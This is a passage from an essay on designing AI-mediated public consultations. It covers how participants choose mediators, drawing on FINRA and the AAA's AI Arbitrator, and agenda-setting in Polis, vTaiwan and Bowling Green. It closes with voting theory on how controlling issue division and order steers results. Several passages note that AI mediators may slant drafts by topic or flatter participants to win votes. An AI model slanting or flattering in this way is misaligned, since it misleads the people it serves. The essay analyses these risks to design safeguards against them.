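When its lists run out of names, the American Arbitration Association appoints someone from its roster without sending a second list. FINRA appoints someone at random, and the parties can object only for cause. This is rare. Of the 30,395 appointments FINRA counted in cases filed and closed between 2020 and 2025, the parties had to accept only 342 random ones, including 125 that replaced an arbitrator partway through a case. The parties disliked these appointments enough that in August 2026 FINRA proposed sending them a new list instead.

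A new list adds delay, and the parties might strike every name on that one too. FINRA's proposal for replacing arbitrators avoids this by giving each side two strikes on a list of five names, or one strike on a list of three. At least one name always remains, provided that the parties on each side can agree on a joint list.

For a large group, appointing the mediator with the fewest objections is a good default. If the 40 opponents object to all five, they lose their influence, because each mediator gets the same 40 objections and the other 60 residents decide. However, some residents may object to any AI mediator, and this default would override them. A human facilitator would be a fairer fallback for them, but the convenor has to budget for one in advance.

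### What participants can know when they choose

Parties need information about the candidates to use their strikes well. FINRA sends parties a report on each arbitrator's full employment history and background. Parties can ask an arbitrator further questions, and if the other side doesn't object, the arbitrator never learns who asked.

Residents can predict less from an AI mediator's background than from a human mediator's, so they should also see its work. The convenor could give every mediator the same six opinions on a neutral topic, such as library opening hours, and show residents the drafts without vendors' names. Residents could then check whether a draft leaves out an unusual view or includes an agreement that nobody expressed. Because the topic is neutral, they are more likely to judge the drafts on quality than on which side benefits.

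A mediator that handles library hours fairly may still slant drafts about the voting age, because slant varies by topic. The convenor should therefore publish the results of a mirrored test on the actual question as well. The drawback is that each side then learns which mediator favours it. Two sides with equal strikes can strike each other's favourites, but in an approval vote the majority can choose a mediator slanted its way. To prevent this, the convenor could set a maximum slant and remove any mediator that exceeds it before the vote, much as FINRA leaves out arbitrators with conflicts of interest.

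People may also prefer a mediator that flatters them. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (Cheng, Chung and colleagues, 2026), 12 students tried an AI mediator in a staged disagreement. Several liked its gentle tone, and one felt it improved the atmosphere even when it gave little help with the substance. The sample is tiny, but vendors competing for residents' votes would have an incentive to praise everyone's contributions. Showing residents only group statements, with no personal replies, would give vendors fewer chances to flatter them.

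### Consent to AI arbitrators

The American Arbitration Association offers an AI Arbitrator, which summarizes the parties' documents and drafts a decision for a human arbitrator to review, edit and issue. It started in autumn 2025 with construction disputes that need no witnesses and now takes commercial cases too.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both parties to consent to a preliminary decision by the AI. If the respondent refuses, the association refunds the claimant's $2,500 fee, and a case that already falls under its rules goes to ordinary arbitration. This is a strong veto with a reasonable default, but the parties can only accept or refuse one system. The AI also selects the human arbitrator. The parties can't strike names from a list, but they can object on grounds such as bias. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page,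 parties can correct the summaries but don't see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft decision.

Parties can try the system first. The law firm Dechert describes a simulator, due in June 2026, that uses the same AI reasoning as the real system to produce simulated decisions. A simulated decision is more informative than a sample on a neutral topic, but a party that loses in the simulator has a good reason to refuse consent.

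Requiring everyone's consent can also mean that few people use a system. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel (2026), reports that the AI Arbitrator had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The system was a few months old and covered a narrow range of cases, so this may change. In a town with hundreds of residents, though, somebody will almost certainly refuse. A convenor could let residents who refuse send written comments to a human reader instead of giving each of them a veto.

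Choosing a mediator also takes time. Parties in arbitration get two to three weeks just to return their lists. An online vote might take only a few days, and a convenor planning a series of sessions could hold one vote for the whole series. The convenor would need to hold another vote if the operator changed the model, because residents would no longer have the mediator they chose.

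## Letting participants write the list of issues

Even when residents choose their mediator carefully, somebody else may write the list of issues it works on. In the Habermas Machine experiments, for example, the researchers and a language model produced every question. Other systems let participants write much of the list. The best documented is Polis, an open-source website for public consultation that dates from 2012. Its developers say they want to shift agenda-setting power from the people who run a conversation to the people who take part (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). Polis does this to some extent, but the convenor, the moderators and the software keep more power than a participant would notice.

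### How Polis works

The convenor starts by writing a prompt, and participants have no say in it. Small and colleagues recommend open questions such as "What problems are you facing?" and advise against leading ones such as "Should we ban all guns?"

The convenor then enters seed statements, which give the first participants something to vote on. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found a median of 23 seeds per conversation. Seeds made up 17.6% of the final list in the median conversation and 77% in the most heavily seeded one. In 61% of the conversations, the convenor also added statements after voting had started.

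Next, participants add their own statements of up to 140 characters. This step gives them the most control, because anyone can raise an issue that the convenor overlooked, and no AI rewrites it. But moderators can reject statements. About half of the conversations used strict moderation, which hides a statement until a moderator approves it. In the others, moderators could remove statements afterwards. Overall, moderators rejected about 45% of submitted statements, though the median rate per conversation was lower, at 14% or 30% depending on the type of conversation. Polis doesn't notify participants of what happened to their statements.

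Participants vote on each other's statements by choosing agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement or pick the next one. The software draws it semi-randomly, giving each statement a weight of

[(1 − *p*) × *a* × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

*S* is the number of votes on the statement, and *a* and *p* are the shares of agree and pass votes, which the software adjusts towards one half when there are few votes. *E* measures how strongly the statement separates participants with different views. The last factor boosts new statements, starting at 9 and falling towards 1 as votes come in.

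The formula favours popular statements. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the weight of one that everyone opposed, if *E* is the same for both. The first few voters can therefore make a statement unlikely to be shown to most participants. Gelauff also found that a bug made the software ignore these weights from March 2025 to July 2026, so the published formula didn't always describe what people saw.

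The software then uses participants' votes to place them on a map, with people who vote alike close together, and divides them into groups. But the developers limited the number of groups to between two and five, so the software can't return a single group even when opinion hardly divides. In 75% of the conversations, it ended with two. Each calculation also starts from the result of the previous one. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations.

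Finally, Polis looks for statements that every group supports. For each group, it divides the number of agree votes plus one by the total number of votes plus two, then multiplies the results across groups. Suppose 80 residents fall into one group and 20 into another, and all 100 vote on two statements.

| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Agree overall | Polis's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
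| Lower the voting age | 76 | 4 | 80% | 0.21 |
| Teach more about government | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 |

A simple count ranks the voting age first, while Polis ranks the lessons first. Polis's method stops a large group from presenting its own wishes as common ground, but it also makes the result depend on how the software divided participants into groups.

### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis was a 2015 consultation on how to regulate Uber, held on vTaiwan, a platform that Taiwan's government built with volunteer programmers. Moats and Tseng report in *Sorting a Public?* that 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 comments. The developers put the number of participants at close to 2,000, about 100 of whom wrote comments. Moderators removed comments they found unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, which left 98.

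In the consultation, people on both sides agreed that Uber drivers should have liability insurance and that the government should regulate fairly and improve the taxi service. This influenced the transport ministry, which then revised several rules. A poll with fixed questions might well have missed the point about improving the taxi service, since the prompt was only about whether Uber's service should follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies.

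The moderator put the insurance issue on the agenda. Moats and Tseng list the first ten comments, which the moderator entered before the consultation opened, and one of them proposed insurance for Uber drivers. Participants later wrote their own versions and voted for them in large numbers, so the support was genuine.

The software sorted people into four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. The developers describe the final two as supporters and opponents of Uber. When Moats and Tseng read the comments and traced who had voted for them, they found that many "opponents" liked Uber's low prices and flexible jobs, and many "supporters" wanted it to carry insurance and obey local rules. Some commenters questioned what the issue was, for example by arguing that Uber was a technology company and not a taxi firm.

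Moats and Tseng acknowledge that they can't separate the software's contribution to the division from other causes. The prompt invited a yes-or-no answer, and the split into two groups came slightly before a run of comments more clearly for or against Uber. Their maps also leave out disagree votes, which may make people look less divided than they were. Still, a reader who saw only the two groups would have learned little about the many people who wanted Uber to stay under stricter rules.

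The moderator also deleted four comments on the second day, possibly because they were too long. Most of them attacked the government for failing to enforce its own laws. A shorter comment, which the moderator probably wrote to replace them, urged the government to suspend Uber and added that citizens didn't need to give their opinions. It received more negative votes than any other comment. The deleted versions might have done better, but almost nobody got to vote on them.

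### vTaiwan's current use of AI

vTaiwan no longer has direct government support. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* reports that five to seven active volunteers run it and that about 50 people attend each event. The volunteers write seeds and collect opinions with Polis. They then use tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to summarise what each opinion group thinks and to find the statements that divide people most, which go to a second round of discussion. AI therefore helps choose which disagreements people spend their time on. Participants vote on whether the summaries represent their views accurately, which gives them some of that control back.

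At one event, the volunteers also had an AI remove offensive or emotional wording from people's opinions. One opinion contained a Mandarin word that can mean either an ordinary driver or someone who collects cash for fraudsters. The AI replaced it with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused participants. Such rewording can change what an issue is about before anyone votes on it.

### Topics and propositions written by AI

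Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to collect ideas for a 25-year plan, then used Sensemaker, an AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, to sort them into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Polygraph's public report, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 votes in February and March 2025. Google says Sensemaker uses the language model Gemini to identify topics and subtopics and assign each statement to them. Gemini then summarises each subtopic using only its own statements, and combines those summaries into an overview. The votes show where residents agree.

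The AI chose the headings for the ideas residents submitted. It kept some small issues visible, such as mental health with ten ideas and special education with five, but it split others. The report lists 21 ideas on homelessness under housing and 59 on homelessness and social services under public safety. The subtopic counts add up to 3,948, and Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* gives a total of 3,940 ideas, so Sensemaker seems to have put almost every idea in only one place. A reader who looked up housing would have found about a quarter of these 80 ideas. Together they would have outnumbered the 77 about restaurant variety, though some of the 59 may concern other social services.

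The organisers also kept a good deal of control. Before the public conversation began, they had set up eight volunteer groups on subjects such as housing and tourism. None was specifically about the environment, although residents submitted 325 ideas on it. The groups used the public's ideas to write recommendations. According to the BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), the firm running the project then combined the recommendations into nine priorities, with guidance from a steering committee.

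Google reports that 90% of the local leaders it surveyed understood the community's wishes better afterwards. The leaders estimated that the AI report had saved them 28 days of work on average. Google Cloud reports that 83% of surveyed residents thought the report would lead to a better plan. These are a vendor's figures, neither account gives the number of people surveyed, and the 83% figure reflects only what residents predicted.

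Participants had less control over the items they voted on in "We the People", a series of conversations about American ideals that Jigsaw ran with the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation. People gave their views in their own words and responded to one another, then voted on propositions that an AI had generated from everything they had said. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* reports over 2,500 participants. The project led to a declaration of 27 shared ideals in April 2026, according to Power 107's *AI polling*.

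This spares participants from voting on hundreds of overlapping statements or fitting a complicated view into 140 characters. Jigsaw also reports that over 90% of participants felt the summary represented their opinions, and nearly 80% felt they understood other people's views better. But people can recognise their own opinion in a summary without knowing whose opinion is missing. The Napolitan Institute (2025) mentions a small minority who rejected freedom and equality as founding ideals, and a list of shared ideals would leave out their view.

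### Who may add items, and how many

The simplest rule is that every participant may add the same number of items, perhaps three. But permission alone doesn't achieve much, since only 15.8% of the participants in Gelauff's data wrote anything. Civic AI's *Polis Deliberation Mirror* shows a March 2026 conversation with 62 participants and 20 statements, but only one account is marked as an author. A convenor could ask everyone to name an issue before showing them any seed statements, which would probably bring in more items and make the seeds less influential.

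An item should need little or no support to enter the discussion, and more to reach a final vote. Madrid's city council, for instance, let any citizen post a proposal on its platform and put those supported by 1% of citizens to a binding public poll. Janssens and Van De Putte (2026), in *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*, report 27,309 proposals between 2015 and 2019, so some threshold was necessary. In a consultation with 300 people, three supporters might be enough to send an item to the final vote.

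The number of seeds should be capped. Polis generally leaves people who vote on fewer than seven statements out of its analysis, so a conversation needs at least seven at the start. A cap of 15 would be workable and well below the median of 23. It should include statements that the convenor adds later, because otherwise the convenor could get around it by adding more once the conversation has started. Participants disagree with seeds more often than with participants' own statements (in Gelauff's data, 29.4% of votes on opening seeds were disagreements, against 17.0%), but even a seed that most people reject affects what they talk about. The two sides of the issue could each write half of the seeds.

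### A right to restore merged or deleted items

Participants can't object to the merger or deletion of their statements unless they know about it. A moderator who rejects a statement should therefore tell its author why and, if it's a duplicate, include the existing statement. For AI-written topics, *Beyond One User and One Model* (2026) recommends linking each one to the participant quotes behind it, so that people can check whether a merger makes sense.

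Some items belong under two headings. The *HDRL Staff Strategy Meeting Report* (2026) describes how staff had ChatGPT sort their ideas into themes, then split an oversized theme and corrected overlaps by hand. They placed 13 ideas under two themes each. In Bowling Green, the same approach could have put all the ideas on homelessness under both headings.

A panel can also approve merged statements before they take effect. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in which a language model condensed overlapping statements, with the aim of keeping participants' own words. The statements became final only when a group with members from all sides considered them fair. This works well for a few dozen statements, but a panel would struggle with thousands.

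### Nine residents out of 300

Suppose a town council asks, "How can we get more young people to take part in local politics?" and 300 residents each send one submission. An AI mediator sorts the submissions into 12 topics and summarises each one. Nine residents write that some teenagers can't attend meetings because they look after a sick relative, and that the council should pay for someone to take over the care while they attend.

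The mediator puts four of the nine submissions about young carers under meeting times, three under help for families and two under costs. These topics contain 40, 30 and 25 submissions, so submissions about young carers make up no more than a tenth of any topic, and no summary mentions them. The council therefore never hears about young carers, even though the mediator hasn't deleted anything.

More topics might have kept the issue on the list, as Bowling Green's small subtopics suggest. But this depends on the tool. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) notes that one existing approach can filter out rare topics. And a council that asked for 12 topics may not want to read 70.

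The council could instead send each resident the summary of the topic that contains their submission and ask whether their point is missing. It then needs a rule for when to restore an issue. The table shows the chance that each rule restores the young carers' issue, assuming the nine respond independently and nobody else reports it missing.

| Rule for restoring an issue | If each of the nine has a 50% chance of responding | If each has a 20% chance |
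|---|---|---|
| Six people ask for it | 25% | Less than 1% |
| Three people ask for it | 91% | 26% |
| One person asks, and at least five original submissions raise it | Over 99% | 87% |

The third rule works best because it counts support that people have already given. Many residents won't answer a second message, and the first two rules treat their silence as a loss of interest. The third rule is also fairly hard to abuse, because a campaign group can't recruit supporters after seeing the topics. The council has to check whether the submissions raise the same issue, but reading nine short texts takes only a few minutes.

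The rule can still fail if none of the nine responds. The council could ask the mediator to list every issue that appears in five or more submissions but in no summary, but a mediator that missed an issue once may well miss it again.

### What an open list costs

Open lists attract more duplicates as they grow. Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that Bowling Green residents had submitted about 5,500 statements by early March, of which nearly 3,500 remained after moderation. Moderators had removed the other 2,000 or so mostly because they judged them redundant. Small and colleagues suggest showing people similar statements as they type, so that they can vote for one instead of adding another. When moderators do merge duplicates, they should record how many people submitted each point, because the merged list would otherwise hide how many people raised it.

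Organised groups can flood the list. Polis recognises participants by a browser cookie, so one person who clears it can count as several. Requiring people to log in makes this harder but may put some of them off. A limit of three items per person helps too, although 50 campaigners can still submit 150. Janssens and Van De Putte add that if a platform sorts proposals by number of approvals, a large, like-minded group can push everyone else's down the list. Random order avoids this, but people then spend time on proposals that hardly anyone supports.

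Items added late get less attention. Only 8.5% of the participants in Gelauff's data came back for a second session, so most early voters never saw what others added later. Polis's boost for new statements can't reach people who have already left. Similarly, *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) found in a simulation that early voters had fewer arguments to choose from than late ones.

The convenor can reduce this problem by closing the list before voting starts. Bowling Green did this only in part, by accepting no new statements in the last week. Gelauff found that when few new statements appeared, the median participant voted on 93% of those available, compared with 15% when the list kept growing. A gap between the two stages would also leave time to restore items. But people couldn't add ideas that occur to them while voting. In the Uber consultation, many comments seem to have been responses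 to earlier ones, and an early deadline would have excluded some of them.

A list written by many people may be inconsistent, just as a town's separate votes on a bus line and a tax cut may be. Warren County's chief executive told Google Cloud that well over half of the ideas in Bowling Green had agreement above 80%, which is encouraging but doesn't help a council choose between them. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is poorly suited to ranking options. Someone still has to decide which items belong together and which the group should vote on first.

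## Dividing the issues and fixing the order of votes

There is a good case for letting an AI mediator decide which issues to group together and which to vote on first. When a group votes on several issues at once, some other combination of decisions can usually beat whatever won last, so the voting has no natural end. Somebody has to divide the issues and end the voting, and a mediator that has read every submission can do this quickly. It can also order linked decisions sensibly, so that a town doesn't approve a bus line and then refuse to pay for it. But how the issues are divided can determine the result, even if every vote is honest.

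### Three members and two budgets

Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay sit on a town committee deciding how much to add to the budgets for evening buses and youth clubs. Each proposal is a pair of numbers in thousands of dollars, with buses first. Dana wants (0, 0), which means no change. Eli wants (10, 2) and Fay wants (4, 9). Of any two proposals, each member prefers the one closer to their own on a graph of the two budgets.

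If they vote on buses alone, 4 wins because it is the median of 0, 4 and 10, so a majority opposes any move up or down. The median on youth clubs is 2, so voting one issue at a time gives (4, 2).

Now suppose members may also propose packages that change both budgets. The table shows how far three packages are from what each member wants.

| Package | Dana | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
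| (5, 3) | 5.8 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| (4, 4) | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Eli and Fay prefer (5, 3) to (4, 2), so (5, 3) wins two to one. Dana and Fay prefer (4, 4) to (5, 3), and Dana and Eli prefer (4, 2) to (4, 4). After three votes the committee is back at (4, 2), in a voting cycle like the one with Ana, Ben and Chloe.

Political scientists proved in the 1970s that such cycles are normal when a group decides several issues together. Unless opinions balance in a very unusual way, no package beats all the others, and a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any package to almost any other. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed this for preferences based on distance, like those of the three members. Norman Schofield extended the result to a wider class of preferences, as the encyclopedia entry *McKelvey–Schofield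 chaos theorem* explains. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, needed only weak assumptions about what people want.

McKelvey points out that the chain of votes can even end at a package that everybody likes less than the one they started with. For Dana, Eli and Fay, this takes three votes.

| Vote | Winner | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|
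| (4, 2) against (10, 7) | (10, 7) | Eli and Fay |
| (10, 7) against (−1, 12) | (−1, 12) | Dana and Fay |
| (−1, 12) against (4, −11) | (4, −11) | Dana and Eli |

The committee ends up cutting $11,000 from youth clubs, which none of the three wanted. Each of them is at least twice as far from their ideal as they would be at (4, 2).

A real committee would probably notice before it got that far. Feld, Grofman and Miller also showed that in models like this one it is much easier to steer votes towards the middle of the group's opinions than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. The theorems show which results a chair could reach in principle, but give little indication of how often chairs reach them.

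### One issue at a time

In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Shepsle (1979) offered an explanation for why legislatures don't move endlessly from one budget to another. He looked at three kinds of rules. A committee system divides the members into smaller groups, a jurisdictional arrangement gives each group its own issues, and an amendment control rule limits how the full body can change a group's proposal.

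Under such rules, a result can be stable even though another package would beat it, because nobody may propose that package. This is called a structure-induced equilibrium. For the three members, (4, 2) is stable as long as each motion may change only one budget, since moving to (5, 3) would change both. A convenor can get the same effect by having the mediator assign each submission to one topic and accepting amendments only within that topic.

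Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, give several reasons to favour voting on one issue at a time. If some package beats all the others, this method finds it. If preferences are based on distance, the result is the same whichever issue comes first. If no package beats all the others, the group still gets a result that it can defend on each issue separately. They add that people are then unlikely to notice packages that would have beaten this result, because these differ from it on several issues at once. This helps a convenor bring the process to an end, but it could also help a convenor hide something from the group.

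### Changing the issues changes the result

The mediator could describe the same budget decision differently, asking first how much to add in total and then how much more the buses should get than the youth clubs. The members' preferred totals are 0, 12 and 13, with a median of 12. Their preferred gaps are 0, 8 and −5, with a median of 0. A total of 12 split equally gives (6, 6).

The increase in spending has doubled from $6,000 to $12,000, although nobody changed their mind and both pairs of questions cover exactly the same choices. Neither pair looks loaded, and many committees would think it responsible to settle the total first.

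In Feld and Grofman's example, a university department might choose a new colleague by deciding first on seniority and then between theoretical and empirical work. It might instead decide first between left and right, and then between big questions and applied problems. Feld and Grofman suspect that some of the procedural haggling in faculty meetings comes from a half-conscious understanding that it matters how a department divides the decision.

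They also proved a limit on how much the division into issues can matter. The limit depends on the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line with no more than half of the members' ideal points on either side, which they call the yolk. If a group decides *m* issues one at a time, and the mediator may replace them only with new issues at right angles to one another (as the total and the gap are), the result stays within √*m* radii of the yolk's centre.

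For Dana, Eli and Fay, the result must be within about 4 of the point (4.8, 3.8). Across every possible pair of issues, it ranges from 2.4 to 6.9 for buses and from 1.1 to 6.1 for youth clubs. This gives the mediator a lot of influence over a small budget, but not enough to reach anything like (4, −11). The yolk usually shrinks as a group grows, so redefining the issues would probably matter less with 300 residents than with six. The limit doesn't apply if the mediator leaves out one of the issues.

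### When a new division helps

Redefining the issues can also leave people better off. Until 1974, the United States Congress voted on spending requests one by one, and the total was whatever they added up to. It then began voting on the total first. In *Voting on multiple issues*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019) asked when such a change helps voters, measuring each voter's loss by the squared distance between the result and what that voter wants.

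In a very large group, voting one issue at a time produces at most twice the smallest possible loss, however the issues are defined. If opinions on one issue are unrelated to opinions on the other, some way of redefining the issues nearly always does better than voting on the original ones. If opinions on the two issues also have the same distribution, without heavy tails, voting on the total and then the difference brings the loss to within about 14% of the minimum. For example, a committee that finances several similar regional hospitals would do better to set the total for all of them first and then divide it.

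This is the strongest argument for giving a mediator some control over the agenda, because a system that has read everyone's opinions can look for the division that suits them best. But the result depends on the group. Settling the total first makes Dana, Eli and Fay slightly worse off, because their squared distances add up to 117 at (6, 6), compared with 105 at (4, 2) and about 95 for the best possible package. Gershkov and colleagues note that an agenda setter could use the same kind of analysis to serve its own interests. A convenor therefore shouldn't let a mediator search for a better division unless the convenor publishes what the mediator was searching for.

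### Proposals that respond to each vote

An AI mediator that writes a new draft after every vote has a further advantage, because it can fit each proposal to the latest result. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who works this way with voters who look ahead. In the paper's example, the setter prefers W to X, X to Y, and Y to Z, the status quo. Three voters could rank the options as follows.

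- The first voter ranks them Z, W, X, Y.
- The second ranks them X, Y, Z, W.
- The third ranks them Y, Z, W, X.

The setter proposes Y, then X, then W.

| Round | Currently in place | Proposal | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | Y | W | X |
| 2 | Y | X | W | X |
| 3 | X | W | W | X |

Voters who look ahead see that every round is a choice between W and X, and two of the three prefer W. The setter therefore gets W, her favourite option, although all three voters would rather have kept Z. They can't keep Z because the setter can always propose Y, which beats it.

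If she had to announce the whole sequence in advance, the best she could get would be X. Fixing the agenda therefore reduces her power in this example but does not remove it, because two of the three voters also prefer Z to X.

Ali and colleagues proved that, given enough rounds, the setter always gets her favourite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds with three or more issues. It also holds when proposals can include payments to particular voters, in which case three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. With only one or two issues, a setter can gain by bundling in other issues, including ones the group has already settled.

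The model assumes that the setter has a favourite and knows what the voters want. An AI mediator may have no goal of its own, though its operator might, and a consistent bias can have much the same effect as a preference. A mediator such as the Habermas Machine fits the second assumption better than most human chairs do, because it reads everyone's opinions and predicts how each person will rank the drafts.

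### The flying club

The best-known experiments on agendas grew out of a large flying club's dispute over the size and make-up of its fleet. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes how earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members disagreed strongly. The club was going to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine were members with preferences of their own, and they had a chance to shape the agenda.

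They then studied the question with laboratory committees, paying participants different amounts depending on which option the committee chose. This let the researchers know everyone's preferences and design agendas to produce a particular result. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They called this a first step and wrote that they did not know the limits of that range or the exact principles behind the agenda's influence.

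The effect therefore appears in experiments as well as in theory, but a convenor can't use those experiments to estimate how large it would be with an AI mediator. Legislatures provide similar evidence. Ali and colleagues cite research finding that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, although some of that influence may come from their staff, seniority and ability to trade favours.

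### Disputes about outcomes become disputes about rules

If rules determine results, people who dislike a result have a reason to attack the rules. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, first published in 1980, Riker (1982) called institutions "congealed tastes". He meant that rules are products of what people want and last only until enough people want something else.

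The three members show how this could happen. Suppose they already know one another's positions and vote on how to define the issues.

| Issues to vote on | Result | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| Buses, then youth clubs | (4, 2) | (4.6, 6.1) |
| The total, then the gap | (6, 6) | (4, 2) |
| 3 × buses + 4 × clubs, then 4 × buses − 3 × clubs | (4.6, 6.1) | (6, 6) |

The third pair of issues is contrived, but it completes a cycle. Each member will vote for the division that leads to the result they prefer, so the committee repeats the same cycle as before. Feld and Grofman report that such a cycle always exists with three voters unless one package beats all the others, and they suspect the same is true for larger groups.

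Shepsle and his fellow political scientist Barry Weingast took the objection seriously and named it after Riker. They answered that rules are harder to change than policies and apply to many future decisions, so people who choose them often can't tell whom they will favour. A later paper, *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle, 2016), discusses an approach that treats the rules as part of a larger equilibrium. On this view, rules last because the people who could change them have no reason to.

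Both replies suit a parliament better than a town consultation. A parliament uses its rules for decades, while a consultation may use its rules only once, on a question everybody knows in advance. A convenor can still make use of uncertainty about who will gain, but only if participants choose how to divide the issues before they know how opinion is split.

### Majorities that contradict each other

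Even without manipulation, a group that votes on every question separately may contradict itself. Suppose its three members agree that the town should run a late bus if and only if it needs one and can afford one.

| | Does the town need a late bus? | Can it afford one? | Should it run one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | No | No |
| Eli | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fay | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

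Each member's views are consistent, but separate majorities say that the town needs a bus, that it can afford one and that it shouldn't run one. An AI mediator could report all three majorities accurately and still produce a statement that makes no sense.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual views, treat all members equally, treat all questions alike and always give consistent answers.

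In practice, groups usually stop treating all questions alike. If the committee votes only on need and cost and lets those answers determine whether to run the bus, the bus runs, although two of the three members oppose it. If it votes only on whether to run the bus, it rejects the bus but can't give a reason that a majority accepts. Voting on the reasons makes sense when the council has to justify its decision in public, while voting on the conclusion is reasonable when residents mostly care about the result. The convenor should choose the method before anyone votes, because choosing afterwards amounts to deciding whether the bus runs.

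Preferences can clash in a similar way. Suppose three members are voting on three projects. Each member wants a different two, and nobody wants to pay for all three. If they vote on all the projects at once, each project gets two votes and all three pass. If they vote on one project at a time, the first two pass and everyone then votes against the third. Voting in sequence avoids the package nobody wanted, but it lets whoever sets the order decide which project fails.

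A sequence of votes can also fail when voters are strategic. In *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, Xia, Conitzer and Lang modelled perfectly rational voters who know one another's preferences and decide issues one after another. Such voters can still end up with a combination of decisions that suits almost nobody.

### Fixing the division in advance

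The simplest safeguard is to fix how the issues are divided and the order of votes before the mediator sees any opinions. Nobody can then choose a division for the result it will produce, unless they can guess what people think. The convenor should also bar the mediator from adding or merging issues once voting begins, since bundling gives an agenda setter more power.

If the convenor fixes the division and order of the issues before collecting opinions, it can't learn from what people write, and it is harder to let participants write the list of issues. A convenor can address the second problem by splitting the process. Residents first name issues without saying what they want done about them. The convenor then closes the list and publishes the division and the order before collecting opinions. The issues people name still reveal something about their opinions (few people who name "late-night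 buses" want fewer of them), but much less than full submissions do.

The extra stage might take a week, and some residents won't return for it, just as few Polis participants came back for a second session. Sending residents one message that asks for opinions on the finished list would probably bring more of them back than expecting them to check a website.

### Ratification by participants

Participants could also approve the division before it takes effect. They might spot that the mediator has separated two issues that belong together, such as a bus line and the tax that pays for it. Their approval makes it harder for the losing side to claim later that the convenor rigged the questions.

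Residents should vote on how to divide the issues before opinions are public. Once Dana, Eli and Fay know one another's positions, they can vote for whichever division leads to the budget they want. Even an early vote is a weak check, because most people can't tell that settling the total first might double the spending. If residents can only accept or reject one proposed division, whoever writes it keeps most of the power. The convenor could instead offer two divisions and, if neither gets a majority, use the plainer one (such as voting on each budget separately).

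For budgets and other questions with numerical answers, the convenor can check how much the division of issues affected the result. If residents state the amount they want for each item, a computer can calculate the medians under several sensible divisions in seconds. If the results are all roughly the same, the rules for dividing the issues aren't worth disputing. If they differ as much as (4, 2) and (6, 6), the convenor should publish both and explain that the division was fixed in advance. This check takes almost no effort, but publishing different results gives the losing side an argument against the outcome.

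### Drawing the order by lot

A lottery prevents anyone from choosing the order. If the issues are unrelated, people vote honestly and the order makes no difference, so a lottery is harmless but adds little. With the three projects, the order matters a great deal because the last one voted on fails. A lottery gives each project a one-in-three chance of losing, which is fair to their supporters, but the result doesn't depend on which project is best.

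A lottery can also produce an absurd order. A town might vote on the colour of a bus before deciding whether to buy it. The convenor should therefore first mark which decisions depend on others, then draw lots only among the orders that place each decision after those it depends on. This leaves some discretion in judging what depends on what, but residents can check a short list of dependencies more easily than a full agenda.

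### A late motion to reopen

Any fixed division may exclude a package that most people would prefer. After the committee settles on (4, 2), Eli and Fay may realise they both prefer (5, 3). A late motion would let them propose it. The motion should come from participants, because a mediator that can both reopen a decision and write its replacement has much the same power as the agenda setter who responds to each vote.

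The group gives up finality if motions are unlimited, because Dana and Fay can reply with (4, 4), and Dana and Eli can then bring back (4, 2). Ali and colleagues note that unlimited reconsideration severely constrains an agenda setter, who prefers a moderate number of rounds to either a single round or an open-ended process. But few residents would accept a consultation that never ends.

Allowing one motion with a higher threshold is a reasonable compromise. Gershkov and colleagues describe earlier research showing that in a large group, if opinions cluster in a fairly regular way, no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average of everyone's preferences. A two-thirds requirement should therefore protect a central result while still letting the group correct a bad one. It adds no protection in a committee of three, because every majority there is already at least two-thirds.

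Finally, the group should vote on the finished package against the status quo. This would have stopped the committee from cutting the youth clubs by $11,000, since Eli and Fay are closer to (0, 0) than to (4, −11) and Dana wanted no change. In the example with four options, only Y can beat Z, so the setter could do no better than Y, her third choice. The extra vote takes a few minutes, but it may leave the group with no change after weeks of work, and it gives people who favour the status quo a second chance to block everything. The convenor should therefore announce it at the start.

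## Rotating the order and wording of options

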